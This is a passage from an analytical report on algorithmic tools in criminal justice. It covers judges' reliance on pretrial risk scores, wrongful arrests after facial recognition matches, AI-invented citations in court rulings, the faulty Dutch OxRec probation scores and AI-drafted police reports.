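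The evidence that judges do not over-rely on risk scores is stronger, at least for the PSA. If the PSA had led the Dane County judge into mistakes, the judge should have made more of them in cases with a printout, but the trial found no significant increase. The Virginia evidence is weaker, because judges who rely on a score less than before may still follow it when it is wrong.

Older research on sentencing guidelines gives more reason for concern about over-reliance. Albright describes a study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used calculation mistakes that had made some recommended sentences too high or too low. They found that the mistakes affected the sentences people received. The study did not involve AI, but it is closer to a direct test of over-reliance than any of the studies of pretrial scores because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong.

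Raji and Liu argue that the Dane County trial may have underestimated the PSA's influence because of its design. People like to decide similar cases in the same way, so a judge who sees scores in only half of cases may pay little attention to them, but might follow them more if they came with every case. Suppose the judge follows the recommendation in 40% of disagreements when half of the cases have a score, and in 60% when all of them do. If always following it would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, the trial would measure an effect of 4 points, while providing scores in every case would have an effect of 6.

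Dane County later adopted the version it had not tested. From January 2020, it provided the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

The trial could instead have overstated the effect if judges have only a limited capacity to respond to high-risk warnings, because they may then follow fewer of them when warnings are common. Raji and Liu ran simulations with the trial's data in which different ways of assigning the PSA to imaginary judges changed the measured effect up to tenfold for non-white women but very little for white men. These results depend on assumptions about how judges behave, so they don't show that the Dane County judge behaved this way. They are still a reason to design the next trial differently, perhaps by giving some judges the score in every case and others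 in none.

Few judges therefore seem to follow pretrial scores blindly. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have made better decisions if they had followed the algorithm more often. There is stronger evidence for concern about the influence of official recommendations. In Kentucky, a cutoff set by the legislature changed many decisions even though it gave judges no new information about the defendants, and a badly chosen cutoff might have changed just as many.

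### From scores to generated text

These findings are a poor guide to tools that draft documents. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded document generation from their review, and the field studies all concern tools that give a number or a short recommendation. A judge can ignore a score more easily than a draft ruling, because rejecting the draft means writing another one. A draft can also influence a decision by leaving out an argument or describing a disputed fact as settled, which a score cannot do.

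It is unclear whether Albright's explanation would apply. A recommendation from the legislature protects a judge from blame, but a judge who signs a ruling with an invented precedent will personally get most of the blame. That gives judges a good reason to check citations, but less reason to look for omitted arguments, which people are less likely to notice.

The method of Angelova and colleagues would be difficult to apply to the reasoning in a judgment, because it requires an outcome that everyone accepts as the measure of a good decision. Bail decisions have such an outcome, at least in law. For cases without one, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment on college admissions, proposes measuring "algorithmic sensitivity", which doesn't assume a right answer. In courts, this measure could show how much drafts influence judges, but not whether judges were wrong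 to be influenced.

The experiment on default judgments comes closer to this kind of work, but its results do not show how often people accepted the assistant's mistakes. A court could find out by providing drafts in a random half of its cases and having reviewers check the final rulings for errors without knowing which cases had drafts. If Raji and Liu are right about exposure, the court would do better to assign whole courtrooms to work with or without drafts, since judges who still write half their rulings themselves may check drafts more carefully than judges who have stopped writing their own.

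## Facial recognition: from investigative lead to arrest

A judge with a risk score also has a police report and can usually see the defendant, but a detective trying to identify a stranger may have only a security camera image until a face search returns a name. If that name is wrong, whether an innocent person goes to jail depends largely on what the detective does next.

### What a match is worth

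Face-matching software turns the face in the detective's picture (the probe image) into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for each photograph in the database (the gallery). Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software ranks the candidates by score.

As an invented example, suppose a gallery holds one photograph each of 10 million people. The software wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between two different people. There is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and if he is, the search finds him 95% of the time. An average search then gives:

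$$\text{false candidates} = 10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

$$\text{true candidates} = 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$$

$$\text{share of candidates who are the culprit} = \frac{0.475}{0.475 + 10} \approx 4.5\%$$

A candidate picked at random is therefore the culprit only about 4.5% of the time, even though the error rate is one in a million.

The ranking helps detectives choose better than they would at random, because the culprit's photograph, if it is in the gallery, will usually score higher than a stranger's. But even a perfect ranking could not make the top candidate right more than 47.5% of the time. In the other 52.5% of searches, the culprit is not on the list, and someone else is still ranked first.

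A poor probe image makes errors more likely. Blur hides the differences between faces, so the culprit's photograph scores lower and more strangers score nearly as high. If the false-match rate rose to one in 100,000 and the chance of finding the culprit fell to 80%, the share of correct candidates would drop to 0.4%. The ranking would also become less reliable.

A bigger gallery contains more culprits, but also more people who look like them. The system that police use across Florida holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, and 221 agencies can search it, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If the gallery in the example grew to 40 million people and the chance that it included the culprit rose to 90%, police would find far more culprits, but the share of correct candidates would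 fall to about 2% unless the agency also made the software stricter.

The similarity score, which police and journalists often call a percentage match, does not solve this problem. A score of 93% measures how similar two faces are by the software's calculation, not the probability that they belong to the same person. That probability also depends on the size of the gallery and on whether the culprit is in it. In a lawsuit over an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, a former security guard swore that the casino's system had sent him up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%. He put the share of false alerts at close to half, while the casino's security director testified that it was around 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

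### Evidence that only repeats the match

Police can make a weak match much stronger by finding corroboration, which is evidence that supports the match and does not derive from it. Investigators most often neglect the requirement that the evidence be independent of the match.

The most common substitute is for an officer to compare the two photographs by eye. In 2021, banks in Maryland sent a picture of a fraudster to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A detective who sought her arrest said he had confirmed the identification by comparing photographs. She spent six months in jail. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her, considers such a check worthless because the search had already selected someone who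 looked like the suspect, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026).

"Worthless" is only a slight exaggeration. If an officer comparing photographs always accepts the culprit and rejects two of the ten false candidates in the example, the share of correct candidates rises from 4.5% to 5.6%.

A line-up can fail in the same way. In Detroit, police ran video from a gas station through face-matching software and put a file photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a photo line-up. The victim of a carjacking picked her. Police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and later admitted that she was the wrong suspect. Even an honest victim with a good memory would be likely to choose her photograph, because the software had found it for its resemblance to the woman in the video. The line-up mostly tested that resemblance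 again, so it added little independent evidence.

Location records are different because they don't depend on what a candidate looks like. Suppose the records place the culprit, but only 1% of the false candidates, in the area on the day of the crime. Ruling out the other candidates reduces the average number of false candidates from 10 to 0.1 and raises the share of correct ones to 83%.

The check works well in the example because a search of a national gallery returns lookalikes from all over the country. In most of the cases in this section, the innocent person lived hundreds of miles from the crime. The check would help much less with a gallery of local mugshots, since many of the wrong candidates would also have been in town. Location records can mislead too, since someone else may use a suspect's bank card, and number-plate cameras record cars rather than drivers. Investigators can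 reasonably ask of any piece of evidence whether it would probably have looked different if the candidate were innocent.

### A correct match to an innocent man

Even a perfect face search can lead police to the wrong person, because the person in the picture may not be the culprit. WLRN's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the case of Nick, a supermarket manager in Jacksonville. A man tried to meet a 13-year-old girl online who was actually an undercover officer. He sent the officer photographs that appeared to be of himself but were of Nick, copied from the internet without Nick's knowledge.

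The software correctly identified Nick as the man in the photographs. A judge signed a warrant, the sheriff's office arrested him, and prosecutors took the case forward. Nick spent a night in jail, and a court then ordered him to live apart from his children, the youngest seven months old. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges, the case had cost the family $45,000 in legal fees and lost wages.

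More accurate software would not have helped Nick. It might have made things worse for him, since officers who trust the match have less reason to ask who sent the pictures. Tracing the account would have been an independent check, and WLRN reports that such ordinary investigative work would have led to the real sender.

### Four lawsuits

Four recent US lawsuits concern arrests that followed a face match. None had gone to trial by November 2026, so much of the public information about them comes from one side.

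| | Alleged in the lawsuit | Admitted by officials | Found by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killinger (Reno, Nevada) | The city failed to train officers, who made thousands of unlawful arrests | The arresting officer testified that he had no corroboration | Nothing yet on the city's liability |
| Dillon (Florida) | An officer left evidence of innocence out of the warrant application | The sheriff who runs the search system calls the arrest wrong; the arresting force has not commented | Nothing yet |
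| Lipps (Fargo, North Dakota) | A detective presented an unchecked match as an identification | Police made mistakes and had no written policy, but deny breaking the law | Nothing yet |
| Osorio (Florence, Kentucky) | A detective relied only on a match and concealed it | Nothing; the detective denies wrongdoing | The allegations, if true, are enough for the case to continue |

In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition cameras misidentified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger showed the police officer several identity documents in his name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the licensing agency, and his sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Biometric Update reports in *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition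 by Reno police* that the officer later accepted full responsibility.

Killinger's case is unusual because the officer already had independent evidence in his hand. He explained it away, which looks like automation bias. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger, but according to court records she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion.

Robert Dillon was arrested in 2024 over an alleged attempt to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition software reportedly gave a "93% match". According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the officer's warrant application did not mention that the probe image was low quality, or that number-plate records suggested Dillon's vehicles were not in the area around that time. It also left out physical differences between Dillon and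 the suspect, and did not mention that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer of the restaurant.

The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's facial recognition search system, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that it was wrong to arrest someone solely because of them (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*, 2026). The office is a defendant in the lawsuit and has an interest in blaming the officer.

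Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother in the Fargo fraud case, was about 1,200 miles away at the time of the withdrawals. Police in West Fargo ran the search and passed the result to Fargo police. Lipps's lawsuit claims that West Fargo police sought no charges because they had nothing to corroborate the match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. If that is true, Lipps spent nearly six months in jail because Fargo police decided to act on the same match, not because of the quality of the software.

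Lipps's lawyer told FOX 9 that an officer in Fargo looked at Lipps's social media before concluding that she was a sufficient match (*Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*). But her profile pictures could confirm only that she resembled the suspect. Her bank records could have shown where she was, and PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that reviewing the evidence that cleared her took five minutes.

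Fargo's police chief later admitted that his officers had wrongly believed the software analysed the banks' security footage. It had searched only for the photograph on the fake ID, so the officers had no software match for the woman at the bank. The chief pointed out that having one's picture on a fake ID does not prove that one used it, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026).

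The city argues in court that other agencies ran the searches and that its detective also used other investigative methods. It denies that he presented the match as a positive identification. But Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city acknowledges it had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition.

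### The ruling in Osorio's case

In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence looked fake and refused. A detective took a clear image of the man's face from the bank's cameras and ran it through a search, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name.

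Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling, describes what allegedly followed. The detective decided that the profile belonged to Osorio. In a sworn complaint, he wrote that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that they showed the same man, but he did not mention facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and took him to Kentucky, where he got bail after about two weeks in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man tried to cash the cheque.

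Osorio sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The detective asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the written claims before either side has produced evidence. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused the request and accepted an expanded version of Osorio's complaint. He reasoned as follows:

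1. A valid-looking warrant normally defeats a claim for false arrest. It does not if an officer obtained it by making false or misleading statements, knowingly or recklessly, and there would have been no probable cause without them.
2. The only link between Osorio and the man at the bank was the reference to investigative tools and matching pictures. Everything else in the sworn complaint described the crime.
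3. The police department's own policy had warned the detective that he could not rely on facial recognition alone. He allegedly did so anyway and did not tell the court.
4. An earlier case had excused an officer for not double-checking information from an FBI file. Meredith held that failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

The detective also claimed qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. He argued that no earlier court had held it unconstitutional to rely solely on facial recognition.

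Meredith replied that a new technology did not require a new precedent, because existing cases barred officers from establishing probable cause with unreliable evidence or obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements. He added that the violation would be obvious even without those cases, and compared the detective to one who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank.

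The comparison is unfair to the software, and Meredith partly conceded this by saying that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. In the invented example, the top candidate could be the right person almost half the time. Probable cause does not require that guilt be more likely than not, so a police lawyer could argue that such a match is enough by itself. But a detective does not know whether the culprit is in the gallery, and so cannot know whether the real chance is near 50% or near zero. Without that knowledge, a judge can learn very little from a high score about whether to sign a warrant.

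The ruling is narrower than its statement that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" suggests. Meredith has not found that the detective did what Osorio alleges, and the detective may still get immunity if the evidence differs from the allegations. Other courts also need not follow a district judge. Osorio alleges that the detective both relied on the match and concealed it. An officer who told the court everything and still got a warrant would have a better defence.

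Meredith also did not have to decide how much corroboration is enough, since in Osorio's account there was none. That question is likely to matter more in practice. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit in August 2025 because the judge held that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Police in her case could cite the victim's choice in the line-up. If courts accept that kind of evidence, detectives can satisfy the law with a step that does little to protect innocent people.

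### At least 16 wrongful arrests

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and policy organisation, said in September 2026 that facial recognition had led to at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States. The ACLU had counted 14 in April.

The real number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher. Someone who proves an alibi may never find out why the police arrested them. Kimberlee Williams did not learn for years that a face search had produced her name, because the police did not mention it when they sought charges, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*. By then the deadline for a lawsuit had passed. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police reports can conceal a search behind wording such as a review of footage and "subsequent investigation". Wrongly accused people who plead guilty may also not be counted.

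The Reno case also suggests how wrongful arrests can go uncounted. The officer who arrested Killinger said he had made possibly hundreds of arrests based on casino matches. If one in a hundred had been wrong, he alone could have arrested several other innocent people.

Still, 16 cases do not show that the technology is usually wrong, since police run far more searches than that in a week. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many people police arrested after a match and how many of them were innocent, and forces do not routinely publish either number.

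### What police gain

Police value face searches mainly for their speed. In *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, the police chief of Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, told News 5 Cleveland that identifications that once took weeks or months now take minutes. He added that in some cases police would never have got a name without the searches. His force ran 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly for thefts.

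One of its cases shows how police should use a face match as a lead. Officers ran a facial recognition search on a man accused of shoplifting headsets and compared the result with his official licence photograph. Two weeks later, police say, he came back to the same shop in the same clothes, and officers arrested him on a warrant. The clothes and the return visit were a different kind of evidence from the face match, although it is unclear how far the warrant relied on the match.

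In New Orleans, police received live alerts from a private network of face-matching cameras and used them in dozens of arrests. Supporters credit the network with a pronounced drop in crime, according to Black Enterprise's *Are AI Police Watching Your Every Move?* (2025). The drop is weak evidence that the network works, for the same reason as the fall in repeat attacks that Spain credits to VioGén. The number of arrests also doesn't establish how many crimes police could not have solved without the alerts.

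Facial recognition probably does help police investigate thefts by strangers, where a clear picture may be the only evidence, but how much it helps is unclear. A police force could find out by recording, for each search, whether it produced a new suspect, whether independent evidence later supported the suspicion, and how the case ended. The force would also learn how often searches had pointed to the wrong person.

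### "Only a lead"

Police forces and software companies agree that a match is only an investigative lead, which can direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. Clearview AI, whose software produced the Lipps match, told A&E Crime + Investigation that its tool "generates leads" and does not make identifications. Florence's policy contained a similar rule, according to Osorio's complaint. So did the policies of West Fargo and the state of North Dakota, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

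The rule may have worked in West Fargo, if the police there did decline to act on the match. It did not apply to police in Fargo, who received the same lead and had no written policy of their own. The same gap exists whenever one organisation runs the search and another makes the arrest. Police in San Francisco and Austin got around local restrictions by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In New Orleans, a city ordinance restricted police searches, but the alerts came from a private group. Any useful rule therefore has to apply to whoever makes the arrest, wherever the match came from.

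In Florence the rule allegedly applied to the right person but still failed. Such rules fail partly because they forbid officers from relying on the match alone but don't say what else is needed, so a glance at a Facebook page can count as further investigation. The ACLU of Maryland makes this criticism of the state's 2024 law on police face searches. Rules also fail because nobody outside the force can enforce them if the warrant application does not mention the search. In a statement about the Williams case, Anne Arundel County police stressed that an independent court official reviews all charges for probable cause. But an official who does not know that an identification began with a face search has no reason to ask what else supports it.

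Detroit's rules deal with the first problem better than most. Its police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or on the basis of a photo line-up that followed from one. The second rule would have stopped them from treating the victim's choice of Porcha Woodruff as enough to arrest her. The city accepted limits of this kind in a settlement with a man whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting, and paid him $300,000. An outsider can enforce a settlement in court, whereas a chief can usually rewrite or ignore an internal policy. Fargo's chief, for instance, announced new limits in March 2026, a week after the force had said that it used the right safeguards, according to *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (MPR News, 2026).

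Even Detroit's rules depend on someone finding out about the face search. Courts can encourage police to disclose it by excluding evidence they obtained without disclosing it. In Cleveland, a face search led detectives to Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect. They got a warrant for his home without telling the judge about the face search, and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. A trial judge excluded the gun because of this omission, and prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

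The Cleveland case shows a drawback of this kind of enforcement. If the gun was the murder weapon, excluding it could let a killer go free because a sentence was missing from a warrant application. That is a good argument for requiring every application to include that sentence and the evidence that does not depend on the match, so that a judge can refuse a weak request before police arrest or search anyone. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Such a law would protect people like Osorio before an arrest instead of leaving them to seek compensation through a lawsuit afterwards.

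## Which errors can be seen, and by whom

Most of the people in the facial recognition cases could eventually show that police had the wrong person, because a time card or a bank record placed them somewhere else. Few other AI errors leave such clear evidence. A defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong risk score has no document proving that he would have come to court.

The *visibility* of an error is whether anyone who can act on it can detect it, and how soon. It depends mainly on three questions.

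1. Is there a reference to check the output against, such as a recording, a database of judgments or a published formula?
2. Does anyone with access to that reference have a reason to check?
3. Does the truth ever come back to the person who used the output?

The answers to the first two questions determine whether someone can catch an error in a particular case. Public fixture lists could have disproved Copilot's invented football match, for example, but nobody checked them in time. The answer to the third determines whether practitioners can learn from earlier cases when to trust the tool. If they never find out how those cases ended, they can repeat the same mistake for a whole career.

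### Why jail hides a wrong prediction

Suppose a tool rates a defendant as low risk, a judge releases him, and he commits a robbery. The court will learn of the error, and newspapers may too. Now suppose the tool rates another defendant as high risk and the judge detains him, although he would have come to every hearing and committed no crime. Guards bring him to court, and nobody can see what he would have done if released, so his case looks the same as one in which detention prevented a crime.

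A court that judges a tool by the errors it can see will therefore misjudge the tool. In the invented example below, the court uses the same tool on the same 100 defendants in both columns, but with a stricter cut-off in the second.

| | 30 detained | 50 detained |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have offended | 12 | 15 |
| Detained, would not have offended | 18 | 35 |
| Released and offended | 7 | 4 |
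| Released and did not offend | 63 | 46 |
| Errors the court can see | 7 | 4 |
| All errors | 25 | 39 |

Under the stricter cut-off, the court detains 17 more harmless people to prevent three offences. Some people may think that worthwhile, but the court cannot see that it is making this trade. The tool seems to have improved, because visible errors fall from 7 to 4 and the share of released defendants who offend falls from 10% to 8%. A judge who learns only from experience will tend to become stricter, because the only mistakes the judge is reminded of involve people who were released.

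Researchers can estimate the hidden errors for a group, as Angelova and colleagues did by looking at how defendants behaved when more lenient judges released them, but this method cannot identify which people in jail would have been harmless. If a developer updates a tool with the court's records, the new data contain outcomes only for people whom judges released, so a mistaken assumption about people they nearly always detain can remain after every update.

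Protection can hide errors in a similar way. If VioGén gives a woman a high score and nobody attacks her while police are guarding her, it is unclear whether the protection worked or the score was too high.

### Rulings that cited things that did not exist

Invented case citations are the most visible errors that language models make in court. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for the case and find that it isn't there, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to. Three American rulings from 2025 show who checks citations in practice.

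In June, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, one of the company's lawyers wrote to him that the ruling misstated the outcomes of several cases and included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the ruling the next day.

In July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that the law did not contain. The state's lawyers asked about these errors within days, and Wingate replaced the order.

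Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October. An intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. In both courts, staff had put the draft on the public record before it went through the usual review.

In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that the trial judge signed. On appeal, the wife pointed out that two of the cases cited in the order did not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had produced the false citations but did not establish this.

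In each case the losing side spotted the errors. The winners could have searched the same databases, but they had little reason to look for faults in a ruling in their favour. The judges had a reason to check but signed the rulings anyway. Much of a court's protection against invented citations therefore depends on the losing side having a competent lawyer. The court loses that protection when nobody opposes the claim, as in default judgments, or when the losing party has no lawyer and no access to a legal database.

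### What a count of detected errors leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed more than 700 cases by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. In most of them, the invented material appeared in documents that lawyers or unrepresented people submitted, not in rulings.

A number like this is easy to misread. If $E$ is the number of errors and $d$ is the share that somebody detects and records, the database contains

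$$D = E \times d$$

Suppose $D$, the number of invented citations detected, is 700. Courts and lawyers have then missed about 78 if they detect 90% of invented citations, and 6,300 if they detect 10%. We cannot tell from the database which is the case, because it contains only $D$. Growth in $D$ is ambiguous for the same reason, since it will rise if lawyers submit more false citations or if their opponents become more suspicious.

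Even an accurate false-citation rate would leave out errors that are harder to find. Someone has to read a real case to discover that a ruling misdescribes it, and has to know of a relevant precedent to notice that the ruling overlooks it. A court could therefore eliminate every invented citation and still not know how often its drafts are misleading.

### Seven years of wrong scores

Dutch probation workers had to use a risk score called OxRec when they advised courts. It contained errors from its introduction in 2018 until 2025, and apparently nobody noticed. The inspectorate reports in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that probation workers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software automatically put the percentage and risk category into each probation report, so the result went to the prosecutor or the court.

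The inspectorate found three defects in the software. The most serious was that it swapped the formula for people in detention with the one for everybody else, so detained people's scores were too low and everybody else's were too high.

The second defect made the software treat anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because the formulas were swapped, these people still got the correct one, the formula for detained people, so the two defects cancelled out in their cases.

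The third error was using a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug problems when predicting any kind of reoffending. With the correct weight, a drug problem raises the predicted rate of reoffending by 77%, but the software raised it by only 67%.

The Dutch version also mishandled two characteristics from the original model. The probation service dropped migration background to avoid discrimination, and dropped severe mental illness because the Dutch data did not include it. Removing them properly would have required recalculating all the other weights. Instead, the software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low. It also gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data.

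### How many scores were wrong?

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million. It calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did. The software's predicted chance of reoffending was never exactly right, but the error was often too small to change the category. For example, a score of 35% instead of 37% is still "medium".

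| Category given by the Dutch software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of combinations were therefore in the wrong category for reoffending in general, and most of those were placed too low. A very rare combination counts as much in the simulation as the most common one, so multiplying 21% by 43,500 does not give the number of people affected each year.

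The direction of the errors could also differ in practice. Three of the four options for time in detention are six months or more, and for these the swap made scores too low. This probably explains why general risk came out too low in 75% of the simulated combinations. But the probation service also advises on many suspects and convicted people who are not in detention, and the swap made their scores too high. If these people are the majority, overestimates may have been more common than in the simulation, and possibly more common than underestimates.

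The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), instead says that the errors led to a wrong assessment of risk in about a quarter of "recommendations". The inspectorate may have rounded 21% up, or added the 21% to the 6% for violent reoffending, which would count some combinations twice. "Recommendations" is also the wrong word, because the simulation included no real advice. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange in parliament, an MP asked about the "quarter" and the state secretary for justice replied with the 21% and the 6%. The most accurate short description is "about a fifth of possible profiles".

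### Why nobody noticed

OxRec's developers had published its formulas and weights, and each report to the court gave the resulting percentage. In principle, a defence lawyer who knew the answers entered for a client could have recalculated the score. The inspectorate praised the probation service for being open about its use of such tools.

The published formulas were correct, however, and the errors were in the program, so people who studied the published model could not find them. Because the list of characteristics was public, Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, was able to warn in 2020 that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. Finding the swap required comparing the published formulas with the program's code or results, and the inspectorate was apparently the first to do this.

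Few people had a reason to make that comparison. The people being scored were unlikely to complain about a score that was too low, and had no obvious sign when it was too high. A typical error was about five or six percentage points, so the wrong score still looked plausible. Workers could not see the weights, so they could not tell which answers had produced a high score. The probation service had no single person or body responsible for the tool and ran too few software tests to find the fault. Before introducing OxRec, it had asked the developers to test the model on Dutch data, but it did not repeat the test afterwards.

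The workers also often do not learn whether the people they assess reoffend. The probation service saw OxRec as a way to make up for this by giving them feedback on their judgment. This feedback used a prediction in place of the actual outcome, so a disagreement with the tool did not show whether the worker was right.

The training podcast compared workers' unaided judgment to a coin toss, which made them even less likely to suspect the tool. A worker who believes the comparison will treat a strange score as evidence of their own mistake. The comparison also made OxRec look better than it was. When the developers tested their model on Dutch data, a person who reoffended had a higher score than a person who did not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The inspectorate classes this as limited predictive power, and the software that staff used applied the model incorrectly.

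Workers' final assessments matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases. The software showed them the result and then immediately asked for their own conclusion, so some of the agreement may come from the order of the screens. Some of the five workers the inspectorate interviewed disagreed about how much freedom this left them. They said they gave the tool as much weight as their own estimate, or let it settle doubtful cases, but also that they could certainly depart from it.

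### The pause, and what remains unknown

The inspectorate told the probation service and the ministry about its first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The government said an earlier pause would have been irresponsible because staff needed new working arrangements. During the pause, workers still assess the risk of reoffending and review each other's advice. The service intends to resume using OxRec once it has fully checked the software, and the government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

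Nobody has established how many real people got the wrong category or what difference it made to them. The ministry argues that nobody can tell whether the errors changed the advice, because advice rests on human judgment, which can't be reconstructed afterwards.

This is true of an individual case but too pessimistic about the cases taken together. If the service still has the answers that workers entered, it could recalculate the scores and identify everyone whose category was wrong. The inspectorate believes that data collected since 2018 could have been used to retrain the model, so at least some of the answers should exist. Researchers could then compare the advice given to people with the same correct score but different displayed scores, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the faulty scores in Allegheny County. The service could also reopen the files of people whose scores were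 too high. The 97 published rulings in which the inspectorate found references to OxRec would be an obvious place to start, though courts publish only some of their rulings.

### When the first draft disappears

Anyone with body camera footage of an incident can check the police report against it, and nothing nearly as good exists for checking a risk score. But it is hard to find someone with time to watch the footage. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video, and officers said that prosecutors and other investigators often could not view it. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) uses this example to explain why police forces want software that can review footage.

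Some tools draft police reports from body-camera audio. The officer edits the draft and signs it. If the department keeps only the signed version, a reader can still compare it with the footage, but cannot tell which sentences came from the software or what the officer changed. An officer accused of inventing a threat can blame the software, and the company can reply that the officer approved the text.

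The department also loses the ability to evaluate its tool. If an audit finds that 3% of the sentences in signed reports are wrong, the software may have got 30% wrong and the officers corrected nine out of ten of those errors, or it may have got 3% wrong and the officers corrected none. The product of $e$ and $a$ in the formula for harm is the same in both cases. A department with careful officers and poor software needs a better tool, but one whose officers sign without reading has a more dangerous problem, because they will also miss any new fault introduced by the next update. Comparing drafts with signed reports would show which problem the department has.

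The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon, a large supplier of police body cameras, designed its drafting tool, Draft One, not to keep the first draft. This is understandable, because extra versions mean more disclosure work and more discrepancies for the defence to use, as in Hertfordshire's trial of ADA. But some of those discrepancies will be real errors, and deleting the drafts makes them harder to find.

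Under California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, police who use AI to help write a report must disclose this in the report and name the program. The officer must sign a statement that the contents are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on.

The law deals well with the first of the three questions, since it preserves the draft as a reference, which departments could otherwise delete. It does less about the second, because storing the draft does not give anyone a reason to open it. A defence lawyer may want to read it, if the disclosure arrives before the client pleads guilty. The department could also compare a sample of drafts with the footage.

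### Events that were not in the footage

Little is known about how often AI makes mistakes with body-camera footage. Mustafa and Husain cite a system that two US police departments routinely used to analyse the sound on their recordings, although nobody had assessed its accuracy. They also cite a randomised trial in which a drafting tool did not make officers any faster. They found no earlier study that tested AI on the video itself.

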